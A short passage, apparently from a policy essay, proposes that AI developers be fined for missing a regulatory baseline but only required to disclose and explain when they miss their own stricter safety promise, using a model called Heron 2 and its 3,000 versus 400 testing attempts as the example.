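The full fine could also be reserved for developers that miss the baseline. A developer that missed only its own stricter promise would have to disclose the failure promptly and explain it, and would be fined only if it hid the failure. Heron 2's developer could then leave the 3,000 attempts in its framework without much legal risk, but it would have to disclose if it stopped at 400.
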